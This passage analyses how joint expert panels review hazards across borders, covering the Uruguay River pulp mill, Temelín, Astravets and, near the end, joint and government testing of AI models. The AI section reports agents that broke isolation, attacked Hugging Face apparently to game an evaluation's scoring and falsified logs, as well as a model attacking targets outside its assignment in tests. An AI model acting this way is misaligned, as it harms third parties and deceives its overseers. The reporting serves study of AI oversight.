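The deadlock ended after both countries had elected new presidents. In June 2016, according to minutes published by the Government of Uruguay (2021), a Uruguayan delegate to CARU told a local meeting that Argentina had had no delegation since December but had just named four people, who would review all the results since 2011 with their Uruguayan colleagues. The committee delivered its report on 26 October, and Argentina's foreign minister received it on 2 November, according to the Argentine Foreign Ministry's *Malcorra received monitoring reports from CARU on the Orion Plant* (2016). The two delegations wrote a joint summary, and the full report of more than 400 pages went online. The measurements were no easier to publish than in 2012, so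 better relations between the governments probably changed the outcome.

The joint report covered 50 visits from June 2011 to July 2015, which should include the 27 visits in the Argentine members' report, but the two reports' results look very different.

| | Argentine members' report, 2013 (27 visits) | Joint report, 2016 (50 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Phenols | Above the permitted level 11 times | Always within the limit |
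| Chromium | Above the permitted level 5 times | Always within the limit |
| Nickel | Above the permitted level 4 times | Always within the limit |
| Phosphorus | Pollution in every sample | Concentration always within the limit; daily load too high 3 times |
| Temperature | Waste water averaged 32°C, compared with 20°C in the river | Above the 37°C limit twice, both times in 2015 |

Lyons and Tudino were still on the committee in October 2016, so a change of members does not explain the difference. Discarded measurements do not explain it either. According to CARU's *Monitoreo conjunto en la Planta Orión (UPM-ex Botnia)* (2016), the scientists agreed to throw out some early results from a Canadian laboratory because they were inconsistent, but these were for substances such as sulphate and calcium.

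The two reports probably applied different standards. The joint report used the limits that CARU and Uruguay set for waste water, such as 0.5 milligrams of phenols per litre. CARU has separate limits for the river itself, and phenols, chromium and nickel sometimes exceeded those, according to the Argentine Foreign Ministry's summary. For temperature, Argentina's scientists compared the waste water with the river's natural temperature instead of a legal maximum. Both sets of figures could therefore be accurate. If the governments had published the measurements and the limits together in 2013, readers could have seen that much of the argument was about which limit should apply.

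The joint report supported Uruguay more than Argentina, but it did not justify Almagro's certainty. Besides the high phosphorus loads, the committee found large solids in the waste water on several visits before May 2014, when the mill installed screens. It also found too much oil and grease once. The phosphorus figures are approximate because the limit applies to a monthly average and the scientists had only one day's measurement per month.

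Argentina's refusal to publish fits the earlier example of an exposed party blocking a favourable report, though its objection to the temperature method may have been sincere. Cascão gave a similar account of Egypt's conduct on the Nile.

Newspapers still disagreed after publication. MercoPress' *Uruguayan pulp mill passes pollution tests* (2016) reported good results for the mill and worse ones for the Gualeguaychú, a tributary on the Argentine side. The committee had also monitored that river's mouth, where iron exceeded the limit on all 50 visits. El Cronista reported that the study confirmed contamination in both rivers and complained that the official summary did not say how severe it was. Rivers and factory waste have different limits, so counting breaches cannot show which is dirtier. But readers who doubted either newspaper could now check the report themselves.

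### A published disagreement about water fleas

The committee now publishes its disagreements. In 2023 it sent samples of the mill's waste water to an Argentine university, which tested whether they harmed *Daphnia magna*, a small water flea. No fleas died or stopped moving in undiluted samples from the first ten visits. In November, 23 per cent died or stopped moving in the first full test and 47 per cent in a repeat, compared with 6 or 7 per cent in clean water. In December, the figures were 17 and 40 per cent, compared with none and 6 per cent in clean water.

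CARU's *Monitoreo conjunto en la planta Orión (UPM-ex Botnia)* (2026) records that three of the four members concluded that the waste had been toxic, because significantly more fleas died in it than in clean water. The fourth, Eugenio Lorenzo, disagreed. CARU's rules describe acute toxicity as usually measured by the dose that kills half the organisms, and the undiluted waste had killed fewer than half.

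The majority seems to have the better reading of the rule that applies to the mill, which forbids waste that is toxic to aquatic life and does not limit this to acute toxicity. Some diluted samples also exceeded the 50 per cent mark in November. But those samples were deadlier than the undiluted waste, with 63 per cent of the fleas dying at four-fifths strength. A simple poison should kill fewer animals as it gets weaker, so something else may have affected the test, and the November results are poor evidence of how toxic the waste was.

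If each country still nominated two members, Uruguay, the host, chose at least one of the three who found toxicity. An expert chosen by the host has little reason to exaggerate the danger, so the three experts' finding is stronger evidence than it would be if only Argentina's two nominees had signed it.

Noticias Ambientales' *A binational report confirmed that the Botnia factory polluted the Uruguay River* shows that publishing a report does not prevent misleading headlines. But the article described the disagreement, which its writer could not have done if the report had been confidential.

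Delay has become the bigger problem. CARU published the 2023 results in May 2026, more than two years after the water fleas died. *Monitoreo en el río Uruguay en la zona de influencia* (González, Juárez and colleagues, 2024) covers conditions in the river in 2019. CARU's *Informe de incumplimientos año 2011 a 2021* (2025) lists breaches for seven parameters over 122 visits, the last of them in December 2021. These reports are useful for studying the mill's history, but the public cannot use them as the early warning the governments wanted in 2010. CARU and the governments may have seen the results much sooner.

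### Four rules for publication

The parties can agree on what to publish before the work starts, when neither knows whom the findings will favour. The panel could write a public summary that every member approves before the governments receive the report. On the Nile, this would have let readers compare Ethiopia's press release with the experts' own words. The members might agree only on something bland, but they can reduce that risk by deciding in advance that the summary must include the standard, the result for each hazard, the size of any breach and the documents the panel did not see.

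A second option is to publish the full report automatically after a fixed delay, with sensitive details removed. The IAEA has a similar rule for its safety reviews of operating nuclear plants. It restricts each report at first but normally makes it public after 90 days unless the host government asks in writing to keep it restricted.

The default matters because a government has to act to keep the report secret, and outsiders know that only the host can do so. They can therefore treat continued secrecy as bad news. A joint panel that copied the rule but let either party object would lose this advantage unless it published who objected and why.

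Someone also has to decide what to remove. If the host decides alone, it can black out an embarrassing result and call it a security risk. An outside member could decide after hearing from the host, and the published text could mark each gap and state the reason. The published text might then omit a drawing of a reactor's guard posts but keep the finding that its emergency pumps had failed a test.

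A right to publish dissent is useful when a majority or a government wants to present a divided panel as united. Members also need permission to quote the evidence behind their disagreement, because readers have little basis for judging a bare objection. The right works less well when only the dissent is published. In 2013, the public could read the Argentine members' detailed scientific report but had only a diplomatic letter from the other side.

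Finally, the panel can leave a sealed copy with a third party, such as a court or an international organisation, so that no government can alter its own copy undetected. The panel could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the text, on the day it signs the report. Changing even one comma would change the string, so anyone could later check whether a leaked or released version was genuine. Bloomberg had to rely on Ethiopia's word about whether the leaked Nile report was genuine.

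The parties need to agree on when the sealed copy can be opened. One sensible trigger would be a public claim about the findings. If a minister announced that the experts had found no danger, the third party would release the passages on that danger. Ministers could still keep the report confidential as long as they did not tell the public what was in it.

Automatic publication seems the best basis for most joint panels, with an agreed summary for readers who won't read all 400 pages and a right of dissent in the same volume. The sealed copy is also useful if the parties expect one government to break the agreement. Hosts may refuse these terms, and a panel with a confidential report can still be better than no panel. If the report is confidential, the exposed party should at least insist that neither side may describe the findings in public.

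### When secrecy does no harm

A confidential report can work well when only the governments need convincing and each has the full text. Two governments might, for example, use one to decide whether to exchange flood data or repair a shared warning system. Their own experts can check the reasoning, and neither government has to rely on the other's summary. Keeping the report secret briefly can also help while they negotiate over repairs, as long as nobody is in danger in the meantime.

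On the Uruguay River, the laboratories sent their full results to CARU, where both countries had delegates, so neither government depended on the other's account. This was not enough, because both governments were also using the results to persuade people who could not see them, including the parliament in Montevideo and the protesters in Gualeguaychú who had blocked the bridge.

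## What happens to the recommendations afterwards

After a panel publishes its report, the host has to carry out the recommendations, such as installing better valves or doing a new flood study, and someone else has to check the work, often after the panel has dissolved. On the Nile, the three governments never completed the joint studies that the panel recommended.

### Why a certificate ages

A certificate goes out of date as the system changes. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty in force since 1996, allows for this by requiring checks throughout a reactor's operation. Before the reactor starts, the host country must show that the plant "as constructed" matches the design. It must then keep checking that the plant's physical state and operation still match the design, and update its safety assessments as it gains experience and new information. The treaty's text is reproduced in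 the ESI-CIL Nuclear Governance Project's *Selected Documents Relevant to Transboundary Consultation on Nuclear Power Development* (2019).

The Czech nuclear plant at Temelín had several safety problems when European experts discussed it in 2001. Plant documents recorded three unrepaired flaws in the metal that exceeded accepted standards, although the operator's justification for leaving them satisfied the regulations. The operator had also started the first reactor before fully introducing its guidelines for severe accidents.

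The reactor vessel would also age, because neutrons slowly make its steel brittle. A brittle vessel could crack if cold emergency water hit it while it was still under pressure, an event called pressurised thermal shock. To guard against this, the operator limited the pressure at each temperature, and the Czech side considered these limits sufficient for "at least the first five years". A certificate that relied on the limits should have been valid only for as long as they were considered sufficient.

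Even a small yearly chance that a plant stops meeting its standard adds up. Suppose a plant meets its standard today, and each year there is a 3 per cent chance that wear, a modification or a change in operation causes it to fall below the standard. If nobody checks or repairs anything, the chance that it still meets the standard after ten years is 74 per cent (0.97¹⁰).

Under the Convention, the host must consult its neighbours about a proposed plant, but its own regulator oversees the later assessments. Other countries can discuss the host's written reports at meetings held at least every three years, but they have no right to inspect the plant. A neighbour that wants further rights has to negotiate them with the host.

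### What a follow-up needs

A useful follow-up agreement has five parts:

1. A numbered list of open issues, so that nobody can quietly drop one or merge it with an easier one. The Czech regulator, SUJB, kept such a list for its reactors. SUJB's *National Report of the Czech Republic under the Nuclear Safety Convention* (2001) ranks problems from I to IV by how far they weaken the plant's layers of protection, and gives the progress on each.
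2. Deadlines, preferably tied to events. "Before the operator loads fuel" is better than "within two years", because a host that is late then has to wait.
3. Agreed evidence of closure, such as a test result or an inspection record. Without it, one side may call an issue closed when the host promises a repair and the other only when it sees the repair working.
4. A right to return. The IAEA's repeated missions to Fukushima let it check the discharge as well as the plan.
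5. A consequence if the host does not do the work.

Experts can write the first three parts, but the last two depend on what the host will accept, which depends on what it wants from the other side.

### Temelín and the Melk agreement

The Czech nuclear plant at Temelín has two Soviet-designed reactors about 50 kilometres from Austria, where voters rejected nuclear power in a 1978 referendum. As the first reactor neared start-up in 2000, Austrian protesters blocked border crossings. On 12 December the Czech prime minister, Miloš Zeman, and the Austrian chancellor, Wolfgang Schüssel, reached an agreement at Melk in Austria with the European Commission's help. The Czech government promised to involve Austria in safety reviews and an environmental assessment, and the Austrian government promised to prevent further blockades.

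The experts first met in Vienna in February 2001, for eight hours. According to Radio Prague's *Czech-Austrian meeting on nuclear safety*, they agreed on a list of issues to clarify before the plant began commercial operation. They later met in Prague, at the plant and in Brussels. The European Commission's *Working Paper Summarising the Outcome of the Expert Mission with Trilateral Participation* (2001) describes the result. The Commission's task was to help the two sides talk, and it did not evaluate the plant's safety. Its experts alone were responsible for the paper, though all three parties had agreed on most of the statements of outcome. This made the exercise weaker than a joint panel that signs a finding.

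Austria raised 29 issues. The experts closed nine, moved ten to regular talks between the two countries, and narrowed the disagreement on the other ten but left them for further review.

| Issue | Austria's concern | Czech answer | Result in July 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas pipelines 900 metres away | A leak could explode, or gas could enter the buildings | Calculations showed that the gas would not reach the site | Closed |
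| Screens in the emergency cooling system | Loose insulation could block them after a pipe broke | Tests showed enough flow, and the operator had modified the screens and insulation | Closed |
| Steam relief valves | They could stick open if water entered them, and start a severe accident | Tests on similar valves showed that they would work | Narrowed |
| Reactor vessel | The operator had not fully analysed thermal shock before start-up | The operating limits were cautious, and a full analysis would follow | Narrowed |
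| Steam and water pipes running side by side | A broken pipe could whip into its neighbours | Stresses were low, and restraints and inspections would prevent this | Narrowed |

The experts sometimes closed an issue without any change to the plant. The Czech side reported finished work on the cooling screens, but on the pipelines it only agreed to consider extra gas detectors that it thought unnecessary. The experts closed both issues, so a count of closures does not show how many led to changes.

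The dispute over the valves was harder to settle because the companies that had tested them kept the detailed data as commercial secrets. Austria also wanted extra valves that could isolate a stuck one, while the Czech regulator considered the existing design sufficient. A working party of the EU Council, which represents the member governments, had separately asked for the proof that the valves would work to be completed, but allowed a flexible timetable. It also rated the vessel analysis and the metal inspections as having "low to moderate safety significance", which made it harder for Austria to present them as reasons to stop the plant.

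The Commission's experts concluded that the parties had reached "a common understanding" on all 29 issues, though they conceded that the parties had not agreed on everything. The first statement is true only if understanding an opponent's position counts as a common understanding.

### The promises of November 2001

Austria had a stronger means of pressure than expert argument, because the Czech Republic was negotiating to join the European Union and every member state had to agree before a chapter of the talks could be closed. On 4 October 2001, the Landtag of Lower Austria, the parliament of a province bordering the Czech Republic, took up a motion urging the Austrian government to block the energy chapter until the operator had fixed the plant's defects (Landtag of Lower Austria, *Geschäftszahl*, 2001). The motion also demanded a study of not operating the plant at all.

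On 29 November Zeman and Schüssel agreed in Brussels that Austria would let the chapter close if the Czech Republic met seven safety demands, as Nuclear Engineering International's *At last an agreement on Temelin* reported. The demands covered several of the issues that the experts had narrowed but not resolved, including the valves, the pipes and the reactor vessel. The two governments also agreed on a "roadmap" for monitoring the work. Meanwhile the operator continued its start-up tests, and the Czech regulator let it raise output from 75 to 90 per cent of full power.

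Other European governments supported some follow-up. The Council of the European Union's *Peer Review Status Report on Nuclear Safety in the Context of Enlargement* (2002) asked member states' representatives to take its conclusions into account in the membership talks. A Czech failure to act could therefore still have hurt the Czech Republic in those talks in 2002.

But much of the promised work was not due for years. In 2001 the Czech side expected to complete the vessel analysis within five years and inspect the pipe restraints within four. It planned to finish proving its vessel inspection method by the end of 2004. The Czech Republic joined the Union on 1 May 2004, so some of these dates fell after Austria could no longer obstruct Czech membership.

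### Did the agreement bind Prague?

The 2001 deal was supposed to put stronger inspection and information duties into the Czech Republic's EU accession treaty. Instead, Austria and the Czech Republic obtained a joint declaration, attached to the accession document, that they intended to abide by the Melk and Brussels agreements. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Attempt to control Temelin rejected*, Czech safety officials were confident that they would only have to follow the roadmap and not negotiate over the plant's safety again.

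The dispute resumed after the Czech authorities gave the plant its final building approval in 2006. In a resolution (*Entschließung*) that December, all parties in Austria's parliament told the government to demand proof that Prague had carried out every outstanding measure. If Prague could not provide it promptly, the government was to take all available legal steps, including bringing a case against the Czech Republic for breaking a binding treaty.

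The Austrian government wrote to Prague in June 2007, alleging a breach. Talks between the two prime ministers then led to a joint commission of members of both parliaments, which started work in July. The deputy Ruperta Lichtenecker and her colleagues wrote in a motion, reprinted in the Austrian Parliament's *Bericht des Umweltausschusses* (2008), that experts then settled some of the less important safety points but left the most important ones unsolved.

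At the commission's third meeting, in December, the Czech minister Cyril Svoboda said the agreement did not bind his country under international law. He argued that it could be binding only if both sides had intended this from the start, and that the Czech side never had. Lichtenecker replied in her motion that both governments had tried to put the agreement into the accession treaty so that the European Court of Justice could enforce it, but had failed because some member states objected.

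Lichtenecker's account comes from one side, but it makes Svoboda's claim about Czech intentions hard to believe, because a government that only wanted to express goodwill had little reason to seek a court's supervision. Prague had the better argument about enforcement, however, because the member states had declined to provide it. Lichtenecker wanted the legal question settled before Austria took further steps, but the environment committee rejected her motion in March 2008.

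The governments also seem to have disagreed about who could declare an issue closed. Austria asked the Czech government to prove to it that the work was complete. The Czech side relied on its own regulator, SUJB, although SUJB reported regularly to the European Union on the plant's status and the operator had asked the IAEA to review known problems with this type of reactor. The Commission's experts partly supported the Czech view by noting in 2001 that Western countries leave licensing to the national authority. Yet a neighbour gains little from a list of commitments if the host's regulator alone decides when the host has met them.

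In a later reply to members of parliament, the Austrian government said that it was continuing the safety dialogue "intensively" and still wanted every measure carried out (Austrian Parliament, *Anfragebeantwortung*). Austria has also used new projects to examine the plant. For example, *Erweiterung Zwischenlager Temelín* (Becker, Decker and Mraz, 2025) reviewed the extension of the plant's spent fuel store for Austria's environment agency. A new project lets a neighbour comment again, but only on the subjects that the new assessment covers.

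### Astravets and the European stress test

Belarus built its first nuclear plant at Astravets, about 20 kilometres from Lithuania and 50 from the Lithuanian capital, Vilnius. Russia supplied the two reactors and most of the money. After the Fukushima accident, the European Union asked its members to carry out "stress tests", studies of how a plant would respond to extreme events such as an earthquake or the loss of all power and cooling. Belarus volunteered in 2011 to do the same.

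Belarus submitted its study in October 2017. ENSREG, the group of European nuclear safety regulators, sent 17 experts for five days in March 2018, and observers from the IAEA, Russia and Iran also attended. ENSREG published the experts' report and recommendations in July. Belarus published an action plan in August 2019, and in July 2020 the reviewers sent it 93 questions about the plan. The pandemic then delayed the reviewers' visit, and the first reactor began supplying electricity that November.

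ENSREG's experts reached the plant in February 2021 to check seven priority issues. That same week, the Lithuanian Ministry of Energy (2021) demanded that Belarus suspend the reactor until it had carried out every recommendation. The ministry was especially angry that the Belarusian regulator still denied that the stress test had found any safety deficits. A regulator that sees no deficit has less reason to insist on a repair. But the denial may have been mostly a matter of wording, since Belarus had put the recommendations into its plan.

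On 3 March, ENSREG approved a preliminary report on the Astravets nuclear power plant by consensus, according to the European Commission's *ENSREG approves the preliminary report on the Astravets nuclear power plant* (2021). Belarus started commercial operation of the plant in June without addressing all the recommendations, which the Commission called regrettable. At the end of August, 15 experts, including some from Lithuania, Austria and the Czech Republic, visited the plant (Nuclear Engineering International's *ENSREG inspection started at the Belarusian NPP*).

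Belarus had implemented 17 of the 22 recommendations by the time ENSREG approved its final report in November, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *ENSREG sees significant progress at Belarus nuclear plant* (2021). The Belarusian news agency Prime Press (2021) reported that Belarus had partly implemented eight of 29 recommendations by February, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The action plan combined ENSREG's recommendations with those in Belarus's own study, which may explain the longer list. The progress was probably real, since a Lithuanian expert on the team had strong reason to object to a false claim of completion.

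The operator, the Belarusian NPP (2021), emphasised the favourable findings, announcing that Belarus had made significant progress and that the action plan reflected all of ENSREG's recommendations. Both statements were accurate, but including a repair in the plan did not mean it had been made. In *The European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group peer review of Belarus national action* (2021), the European Commission promised to follow up on the remaining recommendations.

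ENSREG's published history of the review ends with that report. The figure of 17 out of 22 is evidence of what Belarus had done by 2021, but not of whether those repairs still work in 2026 or whether Belarus has made the other five. The plant has also doubled in size since then, because Belarus put the second reactor into commercial operation in November 2023.

### Why Lithuania still rejects the plant

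Besides the unfinished recommendations, Lithuania objects to the plant's location. A stress test does not assess the choice of site, and later improvements to the reactors' cooling or power supply could not resolve this objection. In 2019 the parties to the Espoo Convention found that Belarus had broken the convention's rules, partly by failing to explain properly why it had chosen Astravets over other sites.

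Lithuania's parliament declared the plant unsafe and a threat to national security in 2017, before ENSREG's experts visited. Lithuania refused to buy the plant's electricity, and in February 2025 the three Baltic states disconnected their grids from those of Russia and Belarus. Lithuania had several motives, including fear of an accident and a wish to stop depending on a power system run from Moscow, so its rejection of the plant is weak evidence about the five recommendations still open in 2021.

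### What the host stood to lose

On paper the Belarusian follow-up was at least as good as the Czech one.

| What a follow-up needs | Temelín | Astravets |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered list | 29 issues in the expert talks, then seven demands | 22 recommendations by ENSREG |
| Deadlines | A roadmap, with some work due after the country joined the Union | A timetable in the national action plan |
| Evidence of closure | Disputed between the two governments | Site visits by European regulators |
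| Right to return | Regular talks between the two countries | Visits with the host's consent |
| Consequence | Possible delay to EU membership, until 2004 | Criticism, but no agreed penalty |

The main difference was that the Czech Republic wanted to join the European Union and Belarus did not. The Union could have great power over candidates. Lithuania itself had agreed to close its Soviet-built plant at Ignalina to join, a far more expensive step than any Austria obtained at Temelín.

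A simple calculation shows how such pressure works. A host that weighs only costs and benefits will make a repair if:

S + (q₀ − q₁) × L > C

C is the cost of the repair and S is its value to the host, for example through fewer accidents. L is what the host would lose if the other side punished it. The chance of punishment is q₀ if the host does nothing and q₁ if it makes the repair.

Suppose a repair costs 10 and is worth 4 to the host in itself, and the host would lose 100 if its entry into the Union were blocked. If the repair cuts the chance of that from 50 to 10 per cent, it is worth 44 to the host (4 + 0.4 × 100), so the host will pay for it. Once the host has joined, its entry can no longer be blocked, so the repair is worth only 4 and the host will leave it undone.

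Pressure also fails if the exposed party will punish the host whatever it does. If the repair cuts the chance of punishment only from 50 to 48 per cent, it is worth 6 and the host still refuses. Astravets was close to this case, because Lithuania refused to buy electricity however many recommendations Belarus carried out. Austria's general opposition to nuclear power created a similar difficulty, but its government made an offer that Prague could accept.

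Belarus nevertheless carried out most of the recommendations without any prospect of membership, so losing a political prize cannot be the whole explanation. Its engineers may have agreed that the changes were worthwhile, which would make S larger than C. Belarus may also have wanted a good report to reassure its own citizens and foreign critics. Or the 17 recommendations may have been cheap to carry out. A count of completed items doesn't distinguish cheap repairs from expensive ones, and at Temelín, according to Lichtenecker, the points the experts managed to settle were the less important ones.

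The experts' authority and the host's fear of loss probably worked together. Experts could persuade a host that a danger was real, which raises S, and persuade other governments that a complaint deserved their support, which raises q₀. Austria alone could delay the energy chapter, but it needed the other members to put its agreement into a treaty, and their experts had rated some of Austria's main concerns as minor. Where a repair was costly and the host doubted that it was necessary, the prospect of loss seems to have mattered more than the experts' advice. Austria obtained the seven promises while it could block the energy chapter. Three years after the Czech Republic had joined, Austria heard that the promises were not binding.

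Neither review kept a reactor from starting. Temelín raised its output while the governments bargained, and Astravets entered commercial operation between two visits by the reviewers. Austria exchanged everything it had to offer for promises. An exposed party with something to offer would do better to release it in stages. For example, the host could deposit 70 million euros with a bank and recover 10 million for each of seven issues it closed. An outside expert would have to decide when an issue was closed, because a host could declare success too early and an exposed party that wanted the plant shut might never admit that anything had improved.

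## Joint and rival testing of AI models so far

No body with members from rival states is publicly known to have assessed an AI model before its release. Competing companies have tested each other's released models. Governments have tested unreleased models with their developers' consent, and friendly governments have run tests together. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks, but neither has announced any access for the other's experts.

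An AI developer is in a host's position because it holds the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds) and the results of its own tests. The exposed parties are harder to identify than the people who live below a dam. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in 2026 nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face using models made by the American company OpenAI. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had also breached one of its government's health data portals. Australia's location did not make it more exposed than any other country.

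| Who examines whom | Example | Before release? | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival companies, each other | Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 | No | A report from each company |
| A government, companies that agree to it | The American and British institutes | Yes | From a bare count of tests to some detailed results |
| Friendly governments, the same models | The international network of AI institutes | No | Findings that mainly concern test methods |
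| Outside investigators, one company | METR's review of the Hugging Face attack | No, after an incident | A report on the incident |
| Rival governments, each other | United States and China | No joint test announced | Statements about a dialogue |

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other

In early summer 2025 OpenAI and its American competitor Anthropic agreed to test each other's public models. Each used its own in-house tests, and both published their results on 27 August. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describe Anthropic's half. They used simulated scenarios to look for sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong. They also examined whether the models would report wrongdoing, try to preserve themselves or help people do harm, and whether they could undermine safety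 tests and human oversight.

For these tests, the companies switched off some safeguards outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests, so the results may differ from those for the finished product. Suppose a model helps with 30 of 100 dangerous requests, and a filter stops 27 of those answers. Testing the model alone gives a figure of 30 per cent, while testing the finished product gives 3 per cent. A report that gives only one of these figures can make the same model look alarming or harmless. The first figure matters if someone steals the model or finds a way round the filter, and the second matters for ordinary use.

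Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic found that two models from its rival OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini, were at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own. Both models reason in steps before they answer, and "aligned" here means that a model behaves as its developers intend. The team was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially about misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) adds that o4-mini, despite its good overall result, was also more willing than o3 to cooperate with abuse. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned.

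OpenAI (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude models were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's when the two conflicted. They did worse than o3 and o4-mini against "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In tests of whether models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions. Refusing this often reduces false statements but makes a model less useful, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it makes the model safer.

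Like a rival expert's approval of a dam, Anthropic's praise is stronger evidence than its criticism, because a company gains nothing obvious by complimenting a competitor. But both companies had a reason to be polite, since a hostile exchange would have made it harder to argue that companies can check one another. OpenAI presented the exercise as support for "accountable and transparent evaluation".

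The exchange of tests was probably more valuable than the exchange of opinions. A developer that uses a test while building a model can fix the failures it finds, so the model will tend to do well on that test later. A rival's tests can reveal problems the developer never thought to look for. Combining the two reports into a ranking of the companies would be misleading, because each company's models had an advantage on its own tests.

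The exercise fell well short of a joint panel. The companies published in parallel, signed no common finding and had no agreed standard that a model could pass or fail. They were rivals, but not host and exposed party in the usual sense, because a dangerous OpenAI model would threaten the public at least as much as it would threaten Anthropic. Customers were also already using the models. By the time the reports came out, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which it described as substantially better on sycophancy, but readers of the exercise had only OpenAI's word for that improvement.

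### Governments and the companies that let them in

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models that the public cannot use yet. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement institute. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, and that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

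By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other parts of the government could take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments, where evaluators can presumably use secret knowledge of weapons or hacking to judge a model's answers.

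This is much better access than Anthropic and OpenAI gave each other, but the public learns much less from it. In its announcement, NIST did not name the models CAISI had tested, describe the tests, give any results or say whether any company had delayed a release. The agreements are meant to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so the company decides what to do about a bad result.

Without results, a reader can infer very little from the fact that CAISI tested a model. If a company submits every model it makes, safe and unsafe models are equally likely to be tested, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A reader can infer slightly more from the company's decision to release the model after the test, because a bad result would sometimes stop the release. If the company would release a safe model with probability 0.95 and an unsafe one with probability 0.6, the ratio is 1.58, and a release would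 raise a 70 per cent chance that the model is safe to 79 per cent.

CAISI also has two jobs that can conflict, testing companies' models and serving as their main point of contact in the American government. One purpose of the agreements is to give that government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". An American citizen may find this acceptable, since the same government is supposed to protect her from dangerous models. But a Chinese official would have little reason to rely on assurances from a competitor's government that assesses its own industry in secret.

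In *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), The Next Web describes results that Britain's AI Security Institute published on 28 September. The institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its assignment. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent.

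Those figures let readers compare two models under the same conditions, which a count of evaluations does not. They describe the underlying model without its filters, so they do not estimate how often it would behave this way for an ordinary customer. They were also published late, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra to customers on 3 September. OpenAI may have known the results much earlier, in which case the delay mattered only to people outside the company and the institute.

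### Friendly governments test together

In November 2024 a group of governments launched an international network of AI institutes. Its first members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, but not China. The members have since run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same released models, including in languages other than English.

Such an exercise tests the methods as much as the models. Suppose one institute finds that a model refuses 80 per cent of harmful requests in Japanese, and another finds that it refuses 60 per cent in Swahili. The model may be less safe in Swahili, but the translators may also have made the Swahili requests sound more innocent, or the institutes may have defined refusal differently. The institutes can find out by exchanging prompts and marking each other's transcripts. Rival governments would need to settle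 the same questions before a joint test, and they would argue much harder if the answers made one country's model look worse.

The exercises are therefore useful practice but weak evidence that rivals could do the same, because nobody had to open a secret model to an opponent. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any government can download and test the model without permission, so a joint panel adds most where the model is still private.

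### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

Outside investigators had deeper access to OpenAI's records after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI was evaluating the agents' hacking skills at the time. In August METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought that they were mainly trying to work out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

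Hugging Face could not have established all this alone, because it could see the break-in but not the messages that led to it. METR's conclusions about the agents' aims depended on records from an evaluation that OpenAI was running. The review therefore had the same weakness as the foreign experts' 1986 account of Chernobyl, which relied on their Soviet hosts' records.

Unlike a dam, an AI system can alter the records that inspectors rely on. According to VOA, the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. An honest company could hand over every file it had and still mislead an investigator, unless it had kept a copy where the agents could not change it. A panel would need to check how the company stored its records before drawing conclusions from them.

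OpenAI, the host of the agents, was also slow to learn what they had done. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face, the exposed party, detected it and disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

METR's review explained one incident and did not certify any model for release. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) a more permanent arrangement in which outside evaluators would work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to admitting them whether or not other companies did. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match the commitment.

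Evaluators inside a company could see a model while there was still time to change it. They would also be less likely to miss a test that the company would rather not disclose. It is not yet clear what either pledge has changed, and a pledge to admit evaluators does not settle most of the questions that determined how useful earlier panels were. An evaluator whom the company chooses and pays, and who needs its permission to publish, is not much more independent than a good internal auditor. Rival governments would probably want their own evaluators inside the company, and neither company has promised to allow that.

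### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials began to discuss AI in their trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced the first dialogue on 24 September. The Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led it during the eighth round of trade consultations. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reported that it took place in New York.

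On 25 September, after a summit in Washington between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced that the two governments would also set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The American side also said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). China's foreign ministry, however, called it the "China-US AI Dialogue" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

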